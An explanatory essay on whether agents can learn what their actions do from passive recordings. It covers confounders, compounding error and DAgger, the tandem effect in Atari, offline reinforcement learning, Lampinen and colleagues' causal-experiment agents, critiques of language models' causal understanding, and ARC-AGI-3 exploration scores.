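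Researchers can sometimes use extra knowledge to make up for situations missing from the recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only fixed recordings, because its designers knew in advance that the previous action was the misleading signal. *GABRIL* (2025) adds data on where people looked while performing the task, which helps the model ignore the rest of the picture.

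Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning performs poorly with a real confounder, even with unlimited data. Another million trades by the same trader would leave P(profit | buy) at exactly 1. More data of the same kind doesn't fix predictor-policy incoherence either, since more games by random players only make the estimate of 1/3 more precise. Games by better players would help, because a diamond would then win more often in the record. The stock-trading model would benefit from trades that somebody made at random, or from a column recording what the trader knew.

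Having the history of a task doesn't solve the problem of hidden factors, even though an agent can often use the history to work out what they are. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reports that using the history worked for methods that train on the learner's own behaviour. For methods that train as if the expert had taken all the earlier actions, success depended heavily on the details of the problem. These methods need the history to identify the hidden factor, but it also contains the agent's own past actions, which the agent may simply repeat, much like the car that keeps braking and the gambler that stays at the wrong machine.

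*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on confounders. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze in the wind. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, but the imitator can't and instead has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, partly because the wind affects both. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls. Across the paper's tasks, methods that used all the available inputs in this way had a success rate near zero.

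Tagor and colleagues then used a diagram of what influences what to decide which inputs were safe, and left out the compass. Their two new methods reached about 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average, but these methods also practise in the maze, so the result doesn't show how well passive data works alone. Plain behaviour cloning, which learns only from the record, reached 89 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze and 71 percent in a large one when given the same safe inputs. With a simulated humanoid it reached only 31 percent, because small errors built up over a thousand or more steps.

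So a confounded record can be quite useful to someone who knows the causal structure. Tagor and colleagues knew it because they had built the environments, but nobody knows it for the whole internet. In some cases, a good policy can't be recovered without further assumptions. According to *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this is generally true when the hidden circumstances differ between the record and actual use and affect only what counts as a good result. If they affect only how the environment responds to actions, imitation can still succeed.

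### What a competent agent must have learned

Some agents do perform well on a wide variety of tasks, and it is natural to think that they must have learned what their actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider an agent that receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one". The number of steps in the goal is its depth, n. The agent must achieve every goal up to that depth with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so that δ is a kind of failure rate. Anybody who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out a world model. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate worked out from the agent's choices, then

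|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent can try an action many times and must choose between two goals, getting a particular result at most r times or getting it more than r times. If the result occurs in about 30 out of 100 tries, a good agent will switch from one goal to the other when r is around 30, so the probability can be estimated from its choices. For an agent with a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 10 percent, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.07 by the formula. Richens and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of each action, because such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

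The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the full state. The last assumption excludes the stock trader's market, where the direction of the price is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim for agents that see only part of the state. Earlier, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that agents that continue to perform well when the environment itself changes must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

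None of this shows that passive data are sufficient. The theorem shows that a competent agent has a model of consequences, however it was trained, but it doesn't imply that a particular kind of training will produce such an agent. A model that has learned from the trader's record is not competent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues expect that some learning through interaction will be necessary in domains where it isn't feasible to learn an accurate model and plan with it over many steps.

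Their own experiment does show that a fixed record can be enough in a favourable case. They trained agents on recorded sequences from a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities from the agents' choices, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But there was no confounder, because the actions in these recordings were chosen at random and the full state was visible, which is rarely the case in records of people doing their jobs.

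The theorem is also weak on rare events, which matters when those events are dangerous. Suppose an action causes an accident 1 percent of the time. For the same agent, with a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 10 percent, the formula allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the risk. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence and still have learned nothing about the accident.

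## What happens when an agent reaches situations its data do not cover?

Even data with no confounders can leave out situations an agent reaches. Recordings of careful drivers, for example, mostly show a car near the middle of its lane and rarely show one with two wheels on the verge. A policy trained to imitate these drivers will still make small steering errors now and then. Each error takes the car further from anything in the recordings, which makes another error more likely.

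### How errors accumulate

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in 1 percent of steps in situations the expert encountered. If that rate held everywhere and errors were independent, the policy would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and would make one error per run on average. But after its first error, the policy may reach situations the expert never encountered, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case, every later step is also wrong. The chance that the first error has happened by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 wrong steps instead of one.

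The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let ε be the error rate in the expert's situations and T the number of steps, and let a bad step cost at most 1. The policy has T opportunities to make its first error, each with a probability of about ε, and that error can spoil at most T steps. In Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound reads

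J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π the cloned policy and π\* the expert's. They cite examples in which the cost really does grow with the square of T. For a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps, the worst case above comes to about 0.5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 2 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the damage.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

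Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and a policy learns to imitate the recording. The policy then performs the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. Ortega and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement to counter delusions, but DAgger uses it to collect examples of recovery.

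To see how this changes the bound, imagine a run in which the learner controls the first few steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Letting the learner control one more step makes a difference only if it departs from the expert there. If u is the most that a single departure can cost when the expert handles everything afterwards, then adding up all T steps gives

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

If an expert driver can always recover from a steering error with an added loss of 3, an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the total loss, whereas the earlier bound allows 100. But if one wrong turn can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for errors that even an expert cannot undo. Also, ε in this bound is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, which may be harder to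 keep low than the error rate in situations the expert reaches.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track the kart could fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. With plain cloning, more laps driven by that person didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data, and never fell after 15.

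In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its data never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger let the policy get stuck and then recorded the actions the expert would take there. The best version covered 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. This version let the expert take some actions in the early rounds, which got Mario unstuck and produced more varied data than leaving him there.

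Errors accumulate much less when they have little effect on what comes next. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue. When trained with the correct previous letters, it reached 83.6 percent accuracy, and DAgger raised this only to 85.5 percent. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same.

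According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), human experts struggle to give useful corrections in DAgger when control keeps switching between them and the policy. A variant called HG-DAgger therefore leaves it to the expert to take over when the system gets into an unsafe state and to hand back control afterwards. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to language-model agents, using a teacher policy as the expert.

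### When demonstrations are enough

For years, the T²ε bound suggested that long tasks need interaction with the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that this conclusion is often too pessimistic by counting the runs that depart at all from the expert, rather than the individual wrong steps.

Suppose that the demonstrations are 1,000 complete drives, and that training finds a policy that agrees with the expert throughout all of them. If this policy departed from the expert somewhere in 5 percent of drives, the chance of its agreeing on all 1,000 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The argument works equally well for drives of 100 steps and of 10,000. It also doesn't matter whether the expert or the policy is driving, because the two drives are the same until the first departure. For a deterministic expert, one who always does the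 same thing in the same situation, the result is

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. J now stands for expected total reward, R is the largest possible total, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to T but not to its square. This is compatible with the older bound, which takes the error rate as given and doesn't say how many demonstrations it takes to reach it.

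The result requires that training maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions, as it does for most language models, that one set of parameters serve every step, and that the policies to choose from include the expert's. If the expert acts partly at random, dependence on the square of the length can return. Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction with the expert can't improve on cloning in general, though it can in particular tasks. In one task they constructed, visiting a certain place immediately reveals which policy the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately goes there learns the task very quickly. Cloning and DAgger wouldn't, because neither explores on purpose.

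In their experiments, longer tasks made little difference for a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, and only a mild difference in a simple car-racing game. Losses grew with length in a task about closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex policy. Each learner was a network of the same design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed for a model learning from human drivers. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning got much worse with length in tasks where the state was only partly visible, and that DAgger suffered less. Its explanation is that losses may grow with length mainly because the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, rather than because it has too few demonstrations.

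A learner can never match a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5 percent, 1 millimetre would become about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

Imitating an expert can make even a stable system, one in which small disturbances die away by themselves, unstable. The proof uses two stable systems, each with its own expert, that a learner can't distinguish from the demonstrations alone. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that matches the demonstrations will make at least one of the systems unstable. In a simulation of such a case, random actions and no action both eventually led to smaller errors than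 any of the learned policies.

The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's record, except those whose policies randomize their actions by an amount that depends on the situation, or carry out several actions before observing again (action chunking). Simple cloning also works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. If the data are not spread out and the system is unstable by itself, no choice of policy helps. These results describe worst cases, however. The simulated walker used by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but its losses didn't grow.

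A fixed dataset can teach an agent to recover from small errors if the expert was deliberately disturbed during recording, because the data then include the expert's corrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that adding random noise to some of the expert's actions is enough to keep errors from growing exponentially when the expert can recover from the disturbances. In one simulated running task, training on such recordings worked about as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert, such as DAgger. In another, with a humanoid body, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed too poorly to reach useful situations.

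### Driving by the recording and driving on the road

Testing a driving policy on recordings, known as open-loop evaluation, is much cheaper than letting it drive, but it hides accumulated error because at every step the recording puts the car back where the human driver was. If a policy leaves the car pointing one degree too far to the left, the error on each frame is tiny. On the road, a car that kept that heading would be about 1.7 metres off its line after 100 metres.

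This helps explain why the better predictor in the Grand Theft Auto experiment was the worse driver. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field published in October 2026, warns that low imitation error doesn't guarantee closed-loop success, and that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that come up during use. Coverage made the difference in the kart experiment, where the successful policy had the same simple design as the one that kept falling but also had data from its own bad positions.

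Open-loop and closed-loop results sometimes agree. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The human's action was easier to predict from the camera image 10 steps earlier than from the current one, perhaps because people take time to react. Policies that acted on these older images completed at least as many tasks as those that used action chunking. Part of the benefit came from accumulating less error, probably because an old image doesn't yet show the policy's latest mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues used prediction error only to analyse how well a policy fit the data, and measured success by having the policy carry out the task.

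### Two learners with the same experience

A learner whose data include rewards can estimate how good each action is and choose for itself instead of imitating. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a learner needs to act during training, in an experiment modelled on Held and Hein's work with kittens. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. Both agents had the same network design and learned from the same data in the same order, but only the active agent chose the moves that produced the data. The passive agent played only when the researchers evaluated it. At the start, the agents differed only in the random initial settings of their networks.

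The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. An agent's greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate. During training, the active agent usually followed this policy but sometimes made a random move.

The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well, even though it learned from the same data that made the active agent good. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents' greedy policies differed in more than 75 percent of situations on average across the 57 games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent preferred and less similar for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew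 during training.

An active agent that overestimates a move will soon try it, get a worse result than expected and lower its estimate. A passive agent with the same wrong estimate can't correct it until the active agent happens to try the move. The carried kittens may have paid less attention, but the passive agent can't have, because it made the same number of updates from the same data as the active agent.

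Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes. Q-learning uses its own estimates of later situations as training targets, a practice called bootstrapping, which could amplify early errors. The data might contain too few examples of the moves that the active agent avoids. And a neural network has to generalise from the moves it has seen to the ones it hasn't, which it might do badly. They tested these by changing one part of the experiment at a time:

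| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It learns from training targets computed by the active agent | It no longer overestimates values, but still fails in all but the easiest games |
| The active agent makes more random moves | It comes substantially closer to the active agent |
| The game sometimes ignores a move and repeats the previous one | Little changes |
| It learns from a larger store of past play | It falls behind more slowly, but still ends up well behind |
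| It makes more updates on the same data | It gets worse |
| It trains only its last layer and shares the others with the active agent | It plays as well as the active agent |
| It learns to copy the active agent's estimates for every move | The gap shrinks greatly and closes in some games |
| 10 to 20 percent of its data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |

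Bootstrapping therefore makes the overestimates worse but isn't the main cause of the failure. Random moves by the agent helped, but random interference by the game didn't, presumably because only the agent's random moves add examples of actions it would otherwise avoid. The tests with shared layers and copied estimates suggest that the problem is how the passive network generalises to rarely tried moves. The tests of network size don't settle this, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether wider or deeper networks reduced the gap.

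In a stricter version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, copied it and stopped training the original. The original kept playing, and the copy learned from those games. Although the copy started out as a skilled player and would at first have played the same way itself, it soon played very badly in all but the easiest games. This also happened when it learned without bootstrapping, by predicting the score that followed each move. Its predictions became accurate for the recorded games, but it overestimated a few moves and chose those when it played.

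They conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed source of data. But they acknowledge that earlier research got strong results from a complete record of 200 million steps of Atari play. They suspect that the size of the record explains the difference, since their agents learned from only the latest million steps at a time. Their agents also used a standard algorithm with no precautions against untried actions.

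### Caution about untried actions

Methods that learn a policy from a fixed record with rewards are called offline reinforcement learning, and their usual precaution is pessimism. The algorithm deliberately lowers its estimate for any action on which it has little data. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pessimistic estimate has the form

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + P̂V̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

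where r̂ is the estimated immediate reward, P̂V̂ is the estimated value of what comes afterwards, and Γ is a penalty that increases with uncertainty.

Suppose a record contains 1,000 uses of one action, of which 70 percent succeeded, and 2 uses of another, both successful. Judged by success rate alone, the second action is better, by 1.0 to 0.7. If an algorithm subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from each rate, where n is the number of uses, the first action scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67 and the second 1.00 − 0.71 = 0.29, so the algorithm picks the action with more data.

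In theory, pessimism greatly reduces what the data must contain. Without it, the guarantees require data on everything that any candidate policy might do. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, a pessimistic algorithm can perform about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the alternatives badly. However, it also avoids untried actions that would have been better. In practice, overestimated values remain a problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as difficult to correct with a fixed record, and proposes choosing actions with lower uncertainty when computing the training targets.

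Pessimism can keep an agent away from a danger it knows nothing about, because the people in the record kept away from it too. It helps much less once the agent is in danger. If a car is already on the roadside verge and the record contains no such situation, every action carries a large penalty, and the penalties don't help the agent choose which way to steer. Pessimism also doesn't correct for a confounder. The stock trader's record contains plenty of purchases, so the penalty for buying would be small even though the estimate is wrong.

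### Records that include mistakes

Records of beginners making mistakes and experts correcting them can cover bad situations without anyone disturbing the expert. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, compared such records with expert demonstrations in an artificial world where a traveller had to cross a 20-by-20 grid to reach a goal. The traveller gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for each ordinary step and 20 for each step into a hazardous zone. The expert took the best route around the hazards, while the novice headed for the goal and ignored them. In the teaching records, the novice set off first, and the expert took over once the traveller had spent two consecutive moves in a hazardous zone.

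For each of ten grids, Yu and colleagues trained one transformer on 100,000 expert routes, none of which started in a hazardous zone, and another on 100,000 teaching records. They then tested the models on new pairs of start and goal. When the novice's direct route was safe, both kinds of model generally did well. When a hazard lay in the way, the models trained on expert routes generally went around it, while those trained on teaching records went through it but still reached the goal. When the start was inside a hazardous zone, the expert-trained models produced no valid routes. The models trained on teaching records often found a way out to the goal, sometimes by the best possible route.

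Both failures make sense for models that reproduce their training data. The expert routes contain no examples of leaving a hazard, and many of the teaching records begin with someone walking into one. The models trained on teaching records had learned enough about the grid to get out of a hazard, but not to avoid it. However, these models didn't really act, because they wrote out the whole route in advance, including the square each move would lead to, and never had to respond to an unexpected result.

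Yu and colleagues then mixed expert routes with teaching records and added a label wherever the novice or the expert took control. The labels were arbitrary symbols, so the models had to learn from the data what each one implied. At test time, the researchers could put the expert label in front of the route the model had to write. With this label, models trained on only 500 expert routes among 100,000 records found the best route past a hazard about 30 percent of the time. Models trained without labels almost never did, and their success rate matched the proportion of expert routes in the data.

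The corrections themselves helped when expert routes made up no more than 5 percent of the data. In that range, the models did worse at avoiding hazards when Yu and colleagues replaced the teaching records with labelled but uncorrected novice routes. With more expert routes, the corrections made no difference. The teaching records were about 6 percent longer on average, but they kept their advantage when the researchers matched the total amount of text.

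The labels also created a weakness. Models trained with a label on every passage failed completely when the test didn't include the expert label. Leaving out some labels during training fixed this. The models could still use the expert label when it was provided, and without it they did as well as models trained without labels.

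## Can a model learn from recordings how to find out what its actions do?

An agent doesn't have to know in advance what every action does if it can find out by trying. No set of recordings will cover every folder on every disk, but recordings may show how an administrator checks what an unfamiliar folder is for, and the same method might work on folders not in the recordings. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to a person who learns science only from a textbook about past experiments and then runs successful new ones.

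### The argument for learning to experiment

Watching a system without touching it usually doesn't reveal which of its variables cause which. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, concluded from this that a system trained only to fit observed data can't reason about actions. But an agent that can act when it is tested can get the missing information then, if it has learned from the recordings how to do so.

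Suppose the record shows experts at work on many systems, each with n variables and its own causal links. In every system, the expert's actions have the form

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), and then do(Xᵢ = x) to reach the goal

The expert sets each variable in turn to see what changes, then uses the results to choose the best action for the goal. The experiments are easy to clone because they follow the same sequence in every system, so a learner should be able to repeat them on a new one. The resulting history contains everything the learner needs to know about the causal links, so passive data can teach it how to choose the right action from that history. Success is therefore possible in principle, but this argument doesn't guarantee that a real network will repeat the experiments on a new system, or that it will draw the right conclusion from results unlike any in its training data.

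This kind of record also avoids the problem with the stock trader's record, which left out what she knew. These experts know nothing about a system's causal links until they experiment, and the record includes all their results. A learner that repeats the experiments ends up with the same information as the experts.

### A causal link that no record contained

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with systems of five variables, A to E. The causal links, their strengths and the amount of noise differed between systems. A variable's value was the weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and a negative total shrank to a fifth of its size. At each step, the agent could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see all the values before and after. After five steps of experiments, it received a cue naming one variable to maximise, and its reward was that variable's value after its action.

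The agent, a transformer, learned by behaviour cloning from experts working on 1,277 causal structures. D never influenced E in these structures, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated because something else influenced both. At test time, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to maximise E. D was the best variable to set in one version of the test, and lay somewhere on the path from the best variable to E in the other. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it couldn't automatically apply to D what it had learned about A. If it had only memorised which variables tend to affect E, it would have ignored D.

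The agent earned close to the maximum possible reward in both versions. Simple rules of thumb can also earn a good reward, however, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules:

| Rule | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Highest value | Repeats the experiment that gave the goal variable its highest value |
| Largest change | Picks the variable whose experiment changed the goal variable most, and reverses the sign if the goal variable fell |
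| Total correlation | Picks the variable with the steepest regression slope against the goal variable, looking at one variable at a time |
| Partial correlation | Does the same while controlling for the other variables |

The first two rules often pick the right action, but not always. Suppose E starts near zero and has two causes, A with a weight of 0.5 and B with a weight of −1.5, and the agent has tried setting each to 4. Ignoring noise, setting A to 4 raised E to 2. Setting B to 4 gave a total of −6, but the system shrinks negative totals, so E only fell to −1.2. Both rules therefore set A to 4 again and get 2. The best action is to set B to −4, which raises E to 6. To find it, an agent has to take into account how the system produces its values. The trained agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any rule, on both familiar and new structures.

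Agents did much worse when they were trained and tested without an experimenting phase, or could only watch the system during it. The variety of causal structures in the training data also mattered. With 428 structures instead of 1,277, the agent coped less well with the new link, and with 195 it did poorly and got worse as training went on. Even the 195 structures came with endless combinations of link strengths, so more examples of the same structures would probably not have helped. However, an agent trained only on systems that didn't shrink negative totals still earned over 75 percent of the possible reward on systems that did.

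Another experiment tested whether an agent can learn to choose which experiments to run. Each system had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The experts experimented only on those five. The researchers kept some sets of five out of the training data. On these sets, the agent learned to set each marked variable exactly once, leave the others alone, and use the results to reach its goal. Experimenting on only some variables is more realistic than trying them all, though a scientist usually has to work out which ones matter without a cue.

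### Finding a hidden rule about objects

In the five-variable systems, the agent could read every relevant number directly. In a harder set of tasks, it saw a room of objects as pixels and had to discover whether colour, shape or texture mattered in each game. It earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in that feature. It first had three practice rounds with a magic wand that could change an object's features. For example, it could turn one of several squares into a triangle and pick it up, and a reward would mean that shape mattered. In the final round it had no wand, and the room held one object with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture.

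The cloned agents did as well with feature combinations that were missing from the training data as with familiar ones. They also managed a test with harder experiments, where changing one object made a different object unique and the agent had to pick up that other object. The training games used this arrangement for at most two of the three features, while the test used it for all three.

Explanations in plain language made a large difference. During training, the agents also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, such as one saying that shape was the hidden feature and the chosen object was the only square. Agents trained on the same expert records without this task learned less easily and generalised worse.

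Explanations could make up even for a completely confounded record. In one set of training games, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the record didn't show which of these mattered. When the researchers later separated the features, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture tended to choose by texture. Explanations can therefore do the same job as an extra column in the stock trader's record stating what she knew, but someone who already knows the answer has to write them.

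### A language model plays the same game

Lampinen and colleagues also turned the game into text for Chinchilla, which had only been trained to predict text. The prompt contained four complete example games, and the feature that counted in each was one of the same two, say colour or shape. The model then played a game in which the third feature counted. At each step, it chose from a short list of options. The researchers had drawn ten prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on new games in which one of the two familiar features counted.

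When the example games included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and the model could write its own, it succeeded on the third feature too. Without them, it had some success on the familiar features but didn't generalise to the new one. The model still did far better than chance when the final round included an unexpected fourth object.

The order of the experiments in the examples mattered a great deal. The experts had always tested colour, shape and texture, in that order, even after finding the answer. In a variation, they stopped once they had found the feature that counted, and Chinchilla did drastically worse when texture was the new feature. Since texture came last, none of the examples showed anyone testing it, and none showed more than one failed experiment. The model could apparently draw a new conclusion from an experiment it had seen, but could hardly come up with an experiment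 missing from its examples.

### When trying things out is too costly

The data in these experiments were passive only for the learner, because they contained the experts' interventions and the results. Lampinen and colleagues point out that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it doesn't make its data merely observational. They expect the internet to contain many descriptions of interventions and their results, from scientific articles to accounts of how somebody fixed a bug. This is plausible, but such descriptions only help where people have experimented and written down what happened. Recordings of careful drivers, for instance, show very few experiments.

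Trying everything also quickly becomes impractical. Five variables need five experiments, but if variables can have joint effects, the agent must also try combinations, and 100 variables make 4,950 pairs. The researchers chose this strategy because it is easy to follow, not because it is efficient. They used small causal structures without loops and gave the small agents exactly the right inputs and outputs for their tasks. They left open whether the approach would work in practice without these simplifications, and expected agents that also train on their own actions to develop more reliable causal strategies.

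The most serious limitation for dangerous actions is that trying something was always harmless. In the five-variable systems, each experiment started with fresh values, so nothing the agent did caused lasting damage. In the object game, a wrong choice meant only a lost reward. An agent that tries every action once will try the fatal one if there is one, and it would learn which command permanently deletes the photographs only by deleting them. Even if each trial carries only a 5 percent risk of an irreversible loss, the agent has just a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 independent trials without one.

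In such cases, the agent would have to learn from the record which experiments to avoid. The test with ten variables gives some reason to think this is possible, because the agent learned to leave certain variables alone. From a record of experts who recognise dangerous trials, an agent might learn to recognise them too, or to choose a safer experiment, such as listing a folder's contents before deleting it. But the agent in the ten-variable test had a cue showing which variables to leave alone, and leaving out an irrelevant variable is much easier than recognising an unmarked danger.

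### The octopus and the parrot

Some critics doubt that text can teach a model anything about the world. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, illustrate this doubt with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

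Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't build one and can only send back a compliment that B often used. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to turn a few sticks into a weapon, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on words can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

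Lampinen and colleagues treat this as an argument about causal structure that language reflects but doesn't show directly. They reply that text often describes interventions, outcomes and explanations, from which a model can learn a strategy to use once it can act. However, their experiments don't show that text alone could prepare a model to handle real objects, such as the coconuts in the octopus example. The small agents were trained on records containing the same kinds of observations and actions as the test, and the objects in Chinchilla's tests existed only as words.

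The octopus argument is weaker for an agent that works at a command line, because the delete command in a forum post is the same string of characters that the agent types, and the computer's response is also text. Bender and Koller partly concede a similar point about Java. They argue that a model trained only on Java code, without inputs or outputs, can't learn what running the code does. But public code also includes unit tests, which state what result the code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. A recorded terminal session contains the same kind of information, with a real result after each command.

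Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) make a different objection in *Causal Parrots*. They accept that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly, but they think the models are reciting what they have read. On this view, a model can say that altitude affects temperature because it has read so in a source like Wikipedia, not because it has worked this out from measurements.

They illustrate this with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. The likely confounder is wealth, so, as with the stock trader's record, the figures alone don't show what would happen if a country ate more chocolate. But the training data may include the statement that wealth explains both, and a model can learn to repeat it. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the fact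 was in its training data.

To prove this, they would have to find the relevant facts in the training data and show that repeating them was the best way to reduce training error. They considered this close to impossible, so they only tested how well models answer causal questions. On 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 got 45 percent right and GPT-4 got them all right. They suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions, because an earlier version of their paper was already online. GPT-3's low score shows that it was weak at this task, but it can't show that the model recited the answers it got right.

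One of their results counts somewhat against the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things with names like Quab and Blaong, and it could not have learned what a Quab causes from an encyclopedia. But six questions are very few, and each one included the causal links the model needed.

Lampinen and colleagues have a stronger reply because they controlled the training data. No record in it contained the influence of D on E, so their agent can't have recited it. Passive training can therefore produce more than recitation. But this agent wasn't a language model, and it needed hundreds of causal structures to learn from. We can't infer from its success whether a language model that correctly describes the effect of a delete command has worked it out or is repeating a forum post.

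### Games without instructions

Newer tests check whether the strongest language models can explore an unfamiliar environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzles for testing AI, says on its *Leaderboard* that its first two tests measured passive fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning about examples that the solver can't influence. For the third, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it built 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it without practice.

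The scoring rewards efficient exploration. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the system scores

(h / a)²

for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating people. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent. This makes blind trial and error nearly worthless. In a preview of the test in 2025, the number of actions only broke ties, and according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a program could make up to 96,000 moves in a game, so trying out actions cost almost nothing.

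Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.50 percent according to revised figures the foundation published in April. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that figure with Astra's 99.9 percent.

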